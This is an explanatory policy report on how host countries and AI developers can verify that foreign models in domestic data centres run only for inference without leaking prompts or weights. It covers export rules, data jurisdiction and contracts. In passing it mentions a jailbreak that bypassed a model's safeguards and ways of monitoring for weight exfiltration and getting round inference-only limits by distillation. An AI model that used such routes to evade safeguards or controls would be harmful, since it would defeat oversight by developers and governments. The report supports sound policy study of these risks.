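# Verifying that foreign AI models in domestic data centres run only for inference and leak neither weights nor data

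## What does each side want proved when a foreign model runs in a domestic data centre?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. Organisations in other countries usually use these models over the internet, and the servers that run them may be anywhere. Some governments want the servers inside their own borders. In May 2026, according to Zee News' *Government pushes Anthropic to host Claude AI models locally*, which relied on unnamed sources, Indian officials were pressing Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to host them in India. The officials thought that banking, telecom and critical infrastructure should not rely entirely on foreign servers. On 5 October, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic's Claude AI Is Now Processing Data Within India* (2026), Anthropic announced that servers in India now process requests sent to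 Claude through the India endpoint of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models.

Running a foreign model on local servers determines where the computation happens, but not who can read the data, who can copy the model or what else the machines do. The host country wants proof that the foreign company is not taking the country's data or training on it. The company, and often its government, wants proof that nobody in the host country copies the model or uses it to cause harm.

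### Weights, inference and training

A trained model consists mostly of weights, numbers that it has learned from data and that determine how it turns an input into an output. A toy model with two weights is enough to show what people can do with them. Suppose that it estimates the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, as

price = 2 × floor area + 10 × number of rooms.

The weights are 2 and 10. For a flat of 50 square metres with three rooms, the estimate is 2 × 50 + 10 × 3 = 130. Computing that estimate is inference, because the model answers a request without changing its weights.

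Suppose the flat sold for 140, which is 10 more than the estimate. Training uses this error to correct the weights. A common rule adds to each weight the error times the input times a small step size, here 0.0001. The first weight becomes 2 + 0.0001 × 10 × 50 = 2.05, and the second becomes 10 + 0.0001 × 10 × 3 = 10.003. The new estimate is about 132.5, which is closer to the true price. Training repeats this step over many sales. Fine-tuning is a smaller, later round of training, as when an estate agent takes the finished weights and runs a few more rounds on sales from one city.

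Large language models have billions of weights, but the toy model has the same security problems. Anyone who copies its two numbers has the model and can run it or alter it. The sale at 140 has left a trace in the weights, although nobody stored the sales record there. Whoever runs the machine for inference can also log every request and send the log abroad, where another machine trains on it.

### The parties

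Five parties have a stake: the developer, which made the model; the developer's government, which can restrict what the company sells and to whom; the operator, which runs the data centre; the host country, where the data centre stands; and the user, which is the bank, ministry or firm that sends the requests. For Claude in India, these are Anthropic, the United States, Amazon Web Services (AWS), India, and organisations such as the National Payments Corporation of India. Anthropic owns no data centre in India and rents capacity from AWS (Lakshmi T, 2026, *Explained*).

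Proof about data or weights does not help a host country that fears the developer's government will suddenly cut off access to the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. Indian access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, but Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that the US government kept its restrictions on Mythos 5. The order was based on the user's nationality, so running the models on a server in Mumbai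 would not have exempted Indian users.

The operator's nationality also matters, because a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they work. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough, because the collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers found no operator for 36% of the total value. Even so, the operator of a data centre in the host country will often also answer to the developer's government.

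### Three hosting modes

Cathal McCarthy of Kore.ai, which sells AI agents, lists five points of control in TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer*: where the data is stored, where inference runs, where the weights are, who holds the encryption keys, and who operates the software that routes requests and checks identities. A different party in a different country may control each one. Who controls them depends mainly on who runs the machines and whether the developer keeps the weights secret (a closed-weight model) or lets anyone download them (an open-weight model).

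In foreign-run hosting, the weights are closed and the developer or a foreign cloud company runs the machines. Claude and OpenAI's models in India are examples. *From data localisation to AI localisation* (Shivam, 2026) describes how AWS moves requests for both between its Mumbai and Hyderabad regions and, according to AWS, never out of India. The cloud company's administrators control the chips, disks and network, and could reach both weights and prompts unless a technical barrier stops them. The developer supplies the weights and their updates, and how much it sees of the prompts depends on its arrangement with the cloud company. The user sees only requests and answers. The host government can pass laws and send inspectors, but it cannot see what happens inside the machines.

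In locally run hosting, the weights are still closed, but a company from the host country runs the machines. The developer has to place its most valuable secret in a building it does not control, where local staff can open a server, attach equipment to it or copy its disks. Shivam reports that Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, offers a platform that combines its own machines with IBM's software for AI agents. This is a partial example of locally run hosting, because a local company runs the machines but IBM supplies agent software rather than the secret weights of a leading model.

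*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposed framework for spreading inference over many operators' machines, lists ways a locally hosted model may still depend on a foreign party: authentication, model downloads, custody of encryption keys, telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running) and remote control services. Each gives the developer some control over the deployment from a distance, but the host could lose access through any of them, and data could also leave through telemetry.

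In open-weight hosting, a local operator downloads published weights and runs them with no link to the developer. The operator can read, copy and retrain the model, while the developer has no access to the operator's copy and cannot recall it. Indian officials find this attractive, and Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports a turn in India towards open-weight models, which organisations can deploy without sending data abroad. Host countries still ask for closed models because the best of them can do more. According to Trilegal, S Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, estimated that the other models available for testing critical code have around 60–70% of Mythos's capability, though no test result accompanies the estimate.

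### Four claims, and who doubts them

Whatever the mode, the parties make or demand some version of four claims:

- host data do not reach the developer;
- the machines use the model only for inference;
- the weights do not leave the data centre;
- nobody misuses the model.

The host government and the user doubt that the data stay away from the developer. Krishnan warned in October 2026 that proprietary models carry "the risk of data transfer". The developer could collect prompts, or the operator could pass on its logs. Data can also leave by accident. Alistair Macrae of the security company e2e-assure told TechTarget that routing software can shift requests to another region at peak load, or debugging records can flow to a monitoring service abroad. Governments can obtain the data too. Macrae points to the US CLOUD Act, under which a lawful order can compel an American provider to hand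 over data wherever the server is.

The developer and its government, in turn, fear exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of the weights out of the data centre. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) names foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders as possible thieves. It adds that a host government may have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations, and that the severity of the risk depends on who operates the site, what work it does and how closely the host country is aligned with the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a reason to limit the number of sites as well. It proposes monitoring inference by confining the weights to a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify and that holds against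 insiders. It says protection against the most capable states could take many years to build, and each new host country adds a location before that protection exists.

Both sides worry that a model could be misused. Anthropic understood the June order as a response to a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. It disputed the danger, saying that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Indian officials worried that someone might use Mythos, which is good at finding weaknesses in software, to attack India's financial system. Users are the most likely to misuse a model, but an operator or the host government could also do so. The parties may also disagree about what counts as misuse, since the same search for software flaws can be used for defence or attack.

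### Two meanings of "inference-only"

Both sides can demand that the model run "only for inference" but mean different things. The host means that its data must not train any foreign model. Krishnan raised this concern too when he warned of models "learning at the cost of our data". The exporter, meaning the developer and its government, means that the host must not fine-tune the weights or use the chips to train its own model. The exporter's meaning is the one that matters for US export licences.

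One side's demand can be met while the other's is not. If a server in Mumbai runs only inference but sends a log of its requests to California, where the developer trains its next model on it, the exporter is satisfied because nobody in India has trained anything, but the host's data has left the country. If a local operator in Hyderabad fine-tunes the foreign weights on Indian records and nothing leaves the building, the host has no complaint, but the operator has broken the exporter's inference-only rule.

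Distillation makes the line between inference and training harder to draw. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". An operator could run the foreign model for inference alone, save its answers, and train a student on other chips. The foreign weights would never change, and an inspector who watched only the machines running the foreign model would see only inference. An inference-only rule therefore has to specify which model, data and chips it covers. Inference also varies in how much it can harm an exporter. Brookings counts inference for research among the activities that make a foreign site especially sensitive, because it contributes to building the next models.

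### Why one side's evidence can expose the other's secrets

Most of these claims would be far easier to check if everyone opened their machines and records. But the weights and the prompts are on the same machines, and each is a different party's secret.

To check for leaks, the host's inspectors could read every message that crosses the boundary of the data centre, but they would need the decryption keys, which would also let them read the weights and software that the developer sends in. The simplest way to check whether someone has altered the weights is to compare copies from before and after, which means giving the inspector the model. Comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, avoids this because neither party has to show the other the file. However, matching hashes show only that this file stayed the same, and would not reveal a second copy or another job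 on the same chips.

The exporter's checks burden the host in the same way. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study and block jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that the policy had real downsides with customers. Such retention may defeat the purpose of using local servers for a bank that moved to them to keep its prompts confidential.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets two competing requirements for a device that records a data centre's traffic. The inspected party must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the inspector must not be able to extract proprietary information from the device. The inspector therefore receives only hashes. The inspected party keeps the contents and, when challenged, supplies them to a secure facility that checks them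 without showing them to the inspector. This design assumes one inspector and one inspected party, but a hosted foreign model involves more parties and inspection in both directions. The weights belong to the developer, the prompts belong to the user, and the operator may be close to either. The host inspects the developer for data leaks, and the developer inspects the host for weight theft.

A separate verification server does not remove the difficulty. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) relies on such a server, and its first listed assumption is that the server executes its code correctly. It suggests protected hardware, simple code that others can monitor, or several servers under independent teams. That may be enough inside one company. But when the two sides are in different countries, they must first agree on who controls the server, because it needs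 both the weights and the prompt to repeat an inference. Confidential computing is one attempt to make that agreement possible. It processes data in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

The hosting mode determines which doubts remain, and whose they are:

| Claim | Foreign-run hosting, closed weights | Locally run hosting, closed weights | Open-weight hosting, no link to the developer |
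|---|---|---|---|
| Host data do not reach the developer | In serious doubt for host and user: foreign companies control the machines and logs | In doubt wherever telemetry, updates or remote support connect to the developer | Little doubt, provided that the link is really absent |
| Inference only, host's meaning: host data train no foreign model | In doubt: logs could feed training abroad | In doubt if prompts or logs can leave | Little doubt, on the same condition |
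| Inference only, exporter's meaning: the host trains nothing with the weights or chips | Less doubt about the weights and chips; users could still distil from answers | In serious doubt: the local operator controls the chips | The exporter cannot prevent fine-tuning; any restriction on the chips remains in doubt |
| Weights do not leave | In doubt: insiders, intruders and host-country legal powers | In serious doubt: local staff also have physical access | Does not arise: the weights are already public |
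| Nobody misuses the model | In doubt: monitoring helps but may expose prompts | In doubt, more so if the developer cannot see the prompts | In serious doubt: the developer can neither monitor use nor withdraw the model |

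## What do export rules demand, and how have operators shown compliance?

Export law gives the developer's government its most direct control over a data centre abroad. When a US company needs a licence to ship chips or weights, the government can attach conditions that bind the site after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licences. In January 2025 it published a rule that controlled model weights and limited what approved foreign data centres could do with them. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026, but the text shows how officials on the exporting side defined "inference-only" in numbers.

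### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The AI diffusion rule added entry 4E091 to the US list of controlled goods and technology. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered the parameters (the values learned in training) of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the control to closed-weight models.

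Fine-tuning counted towards the total. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would have crossed the threshold, although neither step would have crossed it alone.

The rule also set conditions for "validated end users", operators that BIS approves in advance to receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS barred them from training a 4E091 model outside a list of favoured countries, and from renting out machines for such training to companies based outside those countries. They could fine-tune a controlled model, using no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. They could also sell inference. BIS wrote that it would prohibit inference access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

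The cap on fine-tuning was generous, at a quarter of 10^26 operations, or 2.5 × 10^25. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 during training, about 2,000 chips could fine-tune a single model for a year before reaching the limit. The cap would have stopped a host from building a new leading model, but it left ample compute to adapt an existing one or weaken its safeguards. The wording also didn't specify whether fine-tuning by different customers counted together.

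The storage condition was stricter. Approved operators could keep controlled weights in the listed countries. Elsewhere they could do so only if a company from a listed country owned or ran the site and the site met BIS's security standards. They could not keep weights in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Other unlisted countries could therefore have hosted a closed model in a data centre run by a cloud company from a listed country, but not in one that a local company both owned and ran.

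The security standards banned windows in server rooms and required guards to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet its staff and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send out data, and cap the rate at that level. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one for inference or fine-tuning.

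If the weights fill one terabyte, transferring them over six months takes about 64 kilobytes a second. About 320 simultaneous users generate that much traffic if each receives 200 bytes of text a second. Most commercial sites would therefore probably have needed the narrow interface.

BIS checked compliance through reports, records and visits. Operators had to account for their chips at each site twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the security controls every year. None of these requirements measured fine-tuning directly, but operators had to log the use of fine-tuning tools. An auditor checking whether a customer had stayed under 25 percent would have started from those logs.

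BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave companies 120 days to comply, or a year for the main security standards, so the first deadline was 15 May. On 13 May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the Trump administration said it was enforcing the older chip rules instead, so no operator ever had to prove that it had kept to the fine-tuning cap.

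### What binds exporters now

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes lasting doubt about which parts of it still applied. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a replacement, which it said was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The new rule took effect on 19 November, though companies may comment on it until 19 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule deleted entry 4E091 and the validated-end-user status for data centres.

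The US control list therefore no longer includes model weights, and no general rule limits how much a host may fine-tune them. An inference-only condition can still come from an individual chip licence, a government letter to one company or the developer's contract with the operator.

The November rule regulates who uses the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, because the diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a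 licence.

This rule applies equally whether the customer trains a model or only runs one. Its only exception based on use covers systems, such as those in online shops, that are built and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products and content. An exporter using the exception must report the arrangement to BIS. Verifying exclusive use would pose the same problem as verifying an inference-only rule, since the chips that rank products can also do other work.

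National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether companies or persons from embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. WilmerHale says that if the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a violation; National Law Review describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, a local operator has to tell a foreign supplier who its customers are, which a host government may dislike as much as sending prompts abroad.

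If a data centre starts supplying an embargoed company above the threshold after the sale, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

But customer files can be false, and smugglers have evaded export controls on a large scale. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalent chips had reached mainland China illegally by the end of 2025. It also describes a March 2026 US indictment over servers worth billions of dollars that allegedly passed through South-East Asian intermediaries and went undetected for a long time.

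The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian competitor needs one. As with the 2025 storage condition, BIS relies on a company's nationality instead of checking what it does.

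A host country may prefer a Chinese model. Huawei Cloud extended its model service to nine more countries in April 2026, including Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). China restricts technology exports through a commerce ministry catalogue. Additions from 2020 cover techniques such as personalised recommendation and speech synthesis but do not name model weights, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would need a licence to place a closed model in a foreign data centre. US rules may also apply if the site uses US chips. Renting those chips to a Chinese company would count towards the November threshold, but running downloaded Chinese weights for local customers apparently would not, because the computing power goes to those customers.

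### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS can also require one company to get a licence for particular exports without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed letter". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as such a letter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on 12 June. The licence requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models that night. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. According to Alvarez & Marsal, this was because it could not reliably tell the nationality of everyone whose software sent requests.

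On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not ease the requirement for Fable 5, the model with ordinary customers abroad.

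A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the controls after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models". This is hard to reconcile with Trilegal's report that the US government kept its restrictions on Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 remained restricted, the restriction must have had a basis other than the June licence requirement.

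The legal basis was uncertain from the start. Commerce relied on its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to fear such users, but finds no precedent for turning a rule about particular countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner.

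Mayer Brown also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. When a customer in Delhi sends a question to a server in Virginia, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay in Virginia. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the June order set aside, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

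The November rule has the same weakness. It treats a data centre's sale of computing power as something BIS can license, although BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover this service. WilmerHale notes that Congress had still not passed the bill and that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear.

Alvarez & Marsal concludes from the June episode that a country is safer with computing power inside its own secured buildings, because Washington cannot withdraw it through a cloud provider. This is true of chips that the host owns but less true of a closed model. A local operator that held the weights could have kept running them unless the developer had a remote cut-off. However, the letter also required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a country, and the operator might have waited 18 days for a security update.

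### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department also promotes exports through the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose to supply American AI abroad as a package. It took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Alvarez & Marsal, writing in July, expected the programme's security standards to influence later licences, but did not know whether the programme would last or be replaced by something more flexible.

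The firm proposes conditions that could apply to the programme, to individual licences or to a general rule. Operators would have to show who can access the system, what customers use the machines for and that no chips are missing, and show that an independent party has checked these answers. They could choose their own methods, since a university and a cloud company work differently. Large or government-backed sites would undergo the full set of checks, while routine sales in low-risk countries would need much less checking.

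The proposal would go further than the November rule by requiring reports on how people use the chips after delivery, backed by independent verification and automated monitoring of access. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a large operator starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified production at scale. It puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of the programme's total, and says the main bottleneck is a shortage of people who understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering. These figures come from a firm that sells the service, but they suggest that a country cannot set up such a regime quickly when it wants a particular model.

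### How G42 and KAUST show compliance

The white paper offers two sites as proof that strict checks can work, one run by the Emirati company G42 and the other by King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Alvarez & Marsal is the Commerce-approved security consultant for the KAUST machine, and its team helped design and build G42's controls while at another firm. The white paper discloses both roles in a footnote and tells readers to take them into account.

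G42 is a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi with Microsoft among its investors. Its cloud division, Core42, runs its data centres under controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, traces these controls to an assurance agreement between the UAE and US governments. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he says that the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced the design when Microsoft invested in G42. He describes a physical part, meant to stop anyone from diverting the chips, and a "logical" part, which controls who can log in to the systems.

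Neither he nor the white paper names an auditor for G42 or reports what an audit found. Alvarez & Marsal says that the US government validated the controls and that BIS has called them a model for future licences, but it does not describe the tests behind the validation.

Some of its evidence for G42 is weak. It mentions a highly ranked Core42 supercomputer in Buffalo, New York, where the chips would not normally need a US export licence. It also credits the controls with producing Med42, a medical language model, yet its footnote dates the model's announcement to October 2023. Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, so the first version of Med42 seems to predate the controls that Al Kaissi describes.

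A US rule of 14 July 2026 moved the UAE into the group of America's closest export-control partners. The rule kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but made exceptions for UAE government agencies, eight US technology companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 and Core42. According to Mondaq, the exception for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, until about 10 April 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or ask BIS for approval again, and BIS would then consider their compliance record among other factors.

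Nobody seems to know what becoming a US company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control specialists had never seen such a clause and could not say whether G42 would have to register in a US state, sell a majority stake or place its most sensitive business under a separate American board. None of these steps would show an inspector what the chips were doing. A change of owner would make G42 easier to punish under US law, but the machines and most of the staff could stay the same.

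Al Kaissi says the Regulated Technology Environment will remain in full despite the easier treatment. He may be right, and G42 has a reason to keep a clean record before April. But shipments that need no licence carry no new licence conditions, so controls on new chips now depend more on the agreement between the two governments and on G42's undertaking.

KAUST is a better documented case. The university operates Shaheen III, a supercomputer whose AI chip section ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. KAUST and its advisers derived the controls directly from the conditions of the BIS export licence. A university committee set up in 2009 already reviewed proposals to use its research computers. To meet the licence's requirements, KAUST also made this committee responsible for controlling AI models, screening researchers' intended uses of the machine and overseeing their data.

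The white paper sets out the method behind both sites in general terms:

- staff screen each user's identity and affiliations before granting access, and approve projects one by one;
- the operator keeps an inventory of the hardware by serial number and repeats the count periodically;
- it controls the export of weights that users train on the machine;
- it monitors the system continuously and reports to the government;
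- an outside consultant takes part from the design stage onwards.

This describes what a good site should do. It leaves out how many projects KAUST's committee has refused, how often an inventory failed to match and whether the consultant has ever reported a breach. The world ranking shows that KAUST got its machine running at full speed under the licence, but not whether the controls would catch a researcher who lied about a project. Alvarez & Marsal promised a technical annex for the autumn of 2026, with detailed controls and conflict-of-interest rules for consultants like itself.

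The two cases also address a different concern from that of a developer deciding whether to send its weights abroad. G42 and KAUST received American chips, which they use to train models as well as run them, and their controls are meant to keep Chinese and other unwanted users off the hardware. Neither site works under an inference-only rule, and neither is offered as an example of protecting another company's closed model from the people who run the building. Alvarez & Marsal lists protecting trained weights among the field's unsolved problems, whether from direct copying or from distillation through the model's answers.

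### Which conditions can an inspector check?

Conditions are easiest to check when they concern things an inspector can count or visit, such as chips with serial numbers or server rooms. They are harder to check when the inspector has to establish that something did not happen, such as someone making a second copy of the weights or fine-tuning the model for an extra month.

| Condition | What an outsider can check | What still rests on someone's word |
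|---|---|---|
| The chips are at the declared site (2025 conditions, G42, KAUST) | Serial numbers, delivery papers, visits | Where the chips are between visits, unless something monitors them |
| The building and network are secure (2025 conditions, KAUST) | An outside assessor can test controls and inspect the site | That staff follow the procedures for the rest of the year |
| Weights stay in permitted places (2025 conditions) | The declared copy and the devices that hold it | That no other copy exists |
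| Fine-tuning stays below 25 percent (2025 conditions) | The operator's logs, compared with the number of chips | That the logs are complete and describe the jobs correctly |
| Embargoed companies get little computing power (November 2026 rule) | Customer files and company registers | Who stands behind a customer, and for whom it works |
| No foreigner uses the model (June 2026 letter) | Identity documents, if the developer collects them | Who is actually typing, or whose software sends the request |

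The fine-tuning limit is easier to verify than the table suggests. An auditor who knows how many chips a site has can calculate the most training it could have done in a year. If that maximum is below the cap, checking the logs adds little. By the earlier estimate, a site with 500 H100s could not have reached 2.5 × 10^25 operations in less than four years. The method fails for large data centres, where a few thousand chips could be fine-tuning among tens of thousands that answer requests. There, the auditor would need to distinguish training from inference by measurement.

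Better evidence about use and users requires looking more closely at the customers. Alvarez & Marsal calls end-use verification only partially solved, and explains that an inspector must either read the machines' inputs and outputs or rely on indirect signs of what kind of work they are doing. Reading the content conflicts with customers' confidentiality and with data-protection law in Europe and the Gulf. When approved customers serve customers of their own, the operator may never see who those people are. The firm sees promise in confidential computing, which could prove, without exposing the data, that approved software is running, but says the operator would still be responsible for deciding who gets access and for what.

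## What can the host country secure by law and contract?

Export conditions protect the exporter. To protect its own data, a host country can negotiate contracts, sign treaties with the developer's government, and pass laws that bind anyone working on its territory. But a foreign company also has to obey its own country's laws.

### Why location does not settle jurisdiction

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored (Swire 2020, *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control*).

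AWS processes Indian customers' prompts on its own machines, so a US court could order it to hand over any that it still holds in Mumbai. If an Indian company ran the machines and the American developer received no logs, the developer would have nothing to hand over. Cases are harder when the developer doesn't hold the data but may still control them. Some US courts define control as a legal right to obtain the data, while others define it as the practical ability to do so. Under the second definition, a remote support account that can open customers' prompts might give the developer control. A host that wants to keep data out of US courts' reach should therefore limit what the developer can see as well as what it stores.

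Under the CLOUD Act, American officials normally need a judge's warrant, based on evidence of a crime, to read the content of messages stored on foreign servers. The provider can object. It has a special right to do so if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. The United Kingdom and Australia had such agreements in force by 2024. A host country could negotiate one too, but it would have to meet American standards on privacy and rights.

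A host can also forbid companies to comply with foreign orders for data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data can be recognised only if it rests on an international agreement, though other parts of the law may still permit the transfer. Such a rule gives the company a reason to fight the order. If the company loses, it has to choose which country's penalties to risk, and the host cannot be sure which it will choose.

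### The contract terms that matter

A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has a contract with AWS, and AWS has its own contract with Anthropic. AWS's promises do not automatically bind Anthropic. The bank needs equivalent promises from every company that can read its prompts, including subcontractors that handle support or monitoring.

Developers and cloud companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred it from training models on customers' content. AWS stated in its 2025 Bedrock documentation that it did not store prompts and answers or train its own models on them, and that the models' developers could not see them. But a new model can bring new terms, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 in 2026. A customer can ask for a clause that freezes the terms or requires its consent to changes.

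If a contract bans only "training" on customer data, the developer might argue that it can still use prompts to test its next model or build a filter against misuse. A careful customer names and bans each use it objects to. It also looks for exceptions, such as a right to use conversations that employees send in as feedback. But the customer cannot see what goes into a model trained abroad. Checking would require inspecting the developer's training records, and few customers are important enough to demand that.

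A retention limit gives more protection against government demands, because a company cannot hand over data it has deleted. The customer can check its own settings and the stated retention period, but cannot search the provider's backups. A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered many users who had no part in the dispute and remained in force until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for no retention. A bank should therefore prefer a service that never stores prompts to one that promises to delete them after 30 days.

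Legislation helps most with audit rights. A single customer can rarely persuade a large cloud company to admit its inspectors, and usually gets an outside auditor's report instead. The report shows whether certain controls worked during a set period, but it may not cover the model or the developer's staff. The GDPR requires companies that process personal data for others to allow audits, including inspections. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further for banks and insurers. Since January 2025, their contracts for critical computing services must give them and their supervisors unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A host country could require the same for foreign models used in banking or government.

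Contracts often require the provider to tell the customer about government demands, unless the law forbids it. American courts can order the provider not to disclose a demand, so a customer who has heard nothing cannot tell whether there was no demand or the provider was ordered to keep it secret. Some companies publish how many demands they receive, but these totals don't show whether any demand concerned a particular ministry's data.

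Liability clauses determine who pays when a party breaks the contract. Cloud companies usually cap compensation, often at about a year's fees, but a leak of bank records could cost far more. Similarly, a local operator might never be able to compensate the developer for stolen weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. A state guarantee or insurance would help, though neither would make the weights secret again. The host should also check whether the contract excuses the developer if the developer's government orders it to stop service, as happened in June 2026.

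When the contract ends, the customer wants its data back and the developer wants every copy of the weights erased. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave with at most two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve data, and then erase what remains. The customer and the developer can watch a technician destroy a disk, but they can't verify that no other copy exists.

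Fine-tuning complicates the separation, because a model adapted to a ministry's records contains both the developer's original weights and traces of the ministry's data. If the operator stores the changes in a separate file, the ministry can keep or destroy that file while the developer takes back the original. The parties need to agree on this before the fine-tuning starts.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or a separate part of one, in which another state's law applies. The law firm Reed Smith traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia wanted copies of essential government records abroad so that the state could keep working after a cyberattack or invasion. Because a server room is not an ordinary diplomatic mission, the two countries wrote a separate treaty that protects the data embassy from search and seizure by Luxembourg's authorities.

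The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, describes two legal routes, a treaty and a law passed by the host alone. A domestic law is quicker to arrange. Bahrain, for example, has a law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own rules to designated cloud facilities, subject to case-by-case approval. A treaty gives the guest stronger protection, because the host's parliament can change a domestic law without another country's agreement.

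Estonia stored its own data in Luxembourg for its own use, and Luxembourg had no stake in the contents. A foreign developer's machines, however, would also hold the host's prompts, so applying the law of the developer's country to the whole room would protect the weights but might expose the prompts.

### The three hubs in Saudi Arabia's draft law

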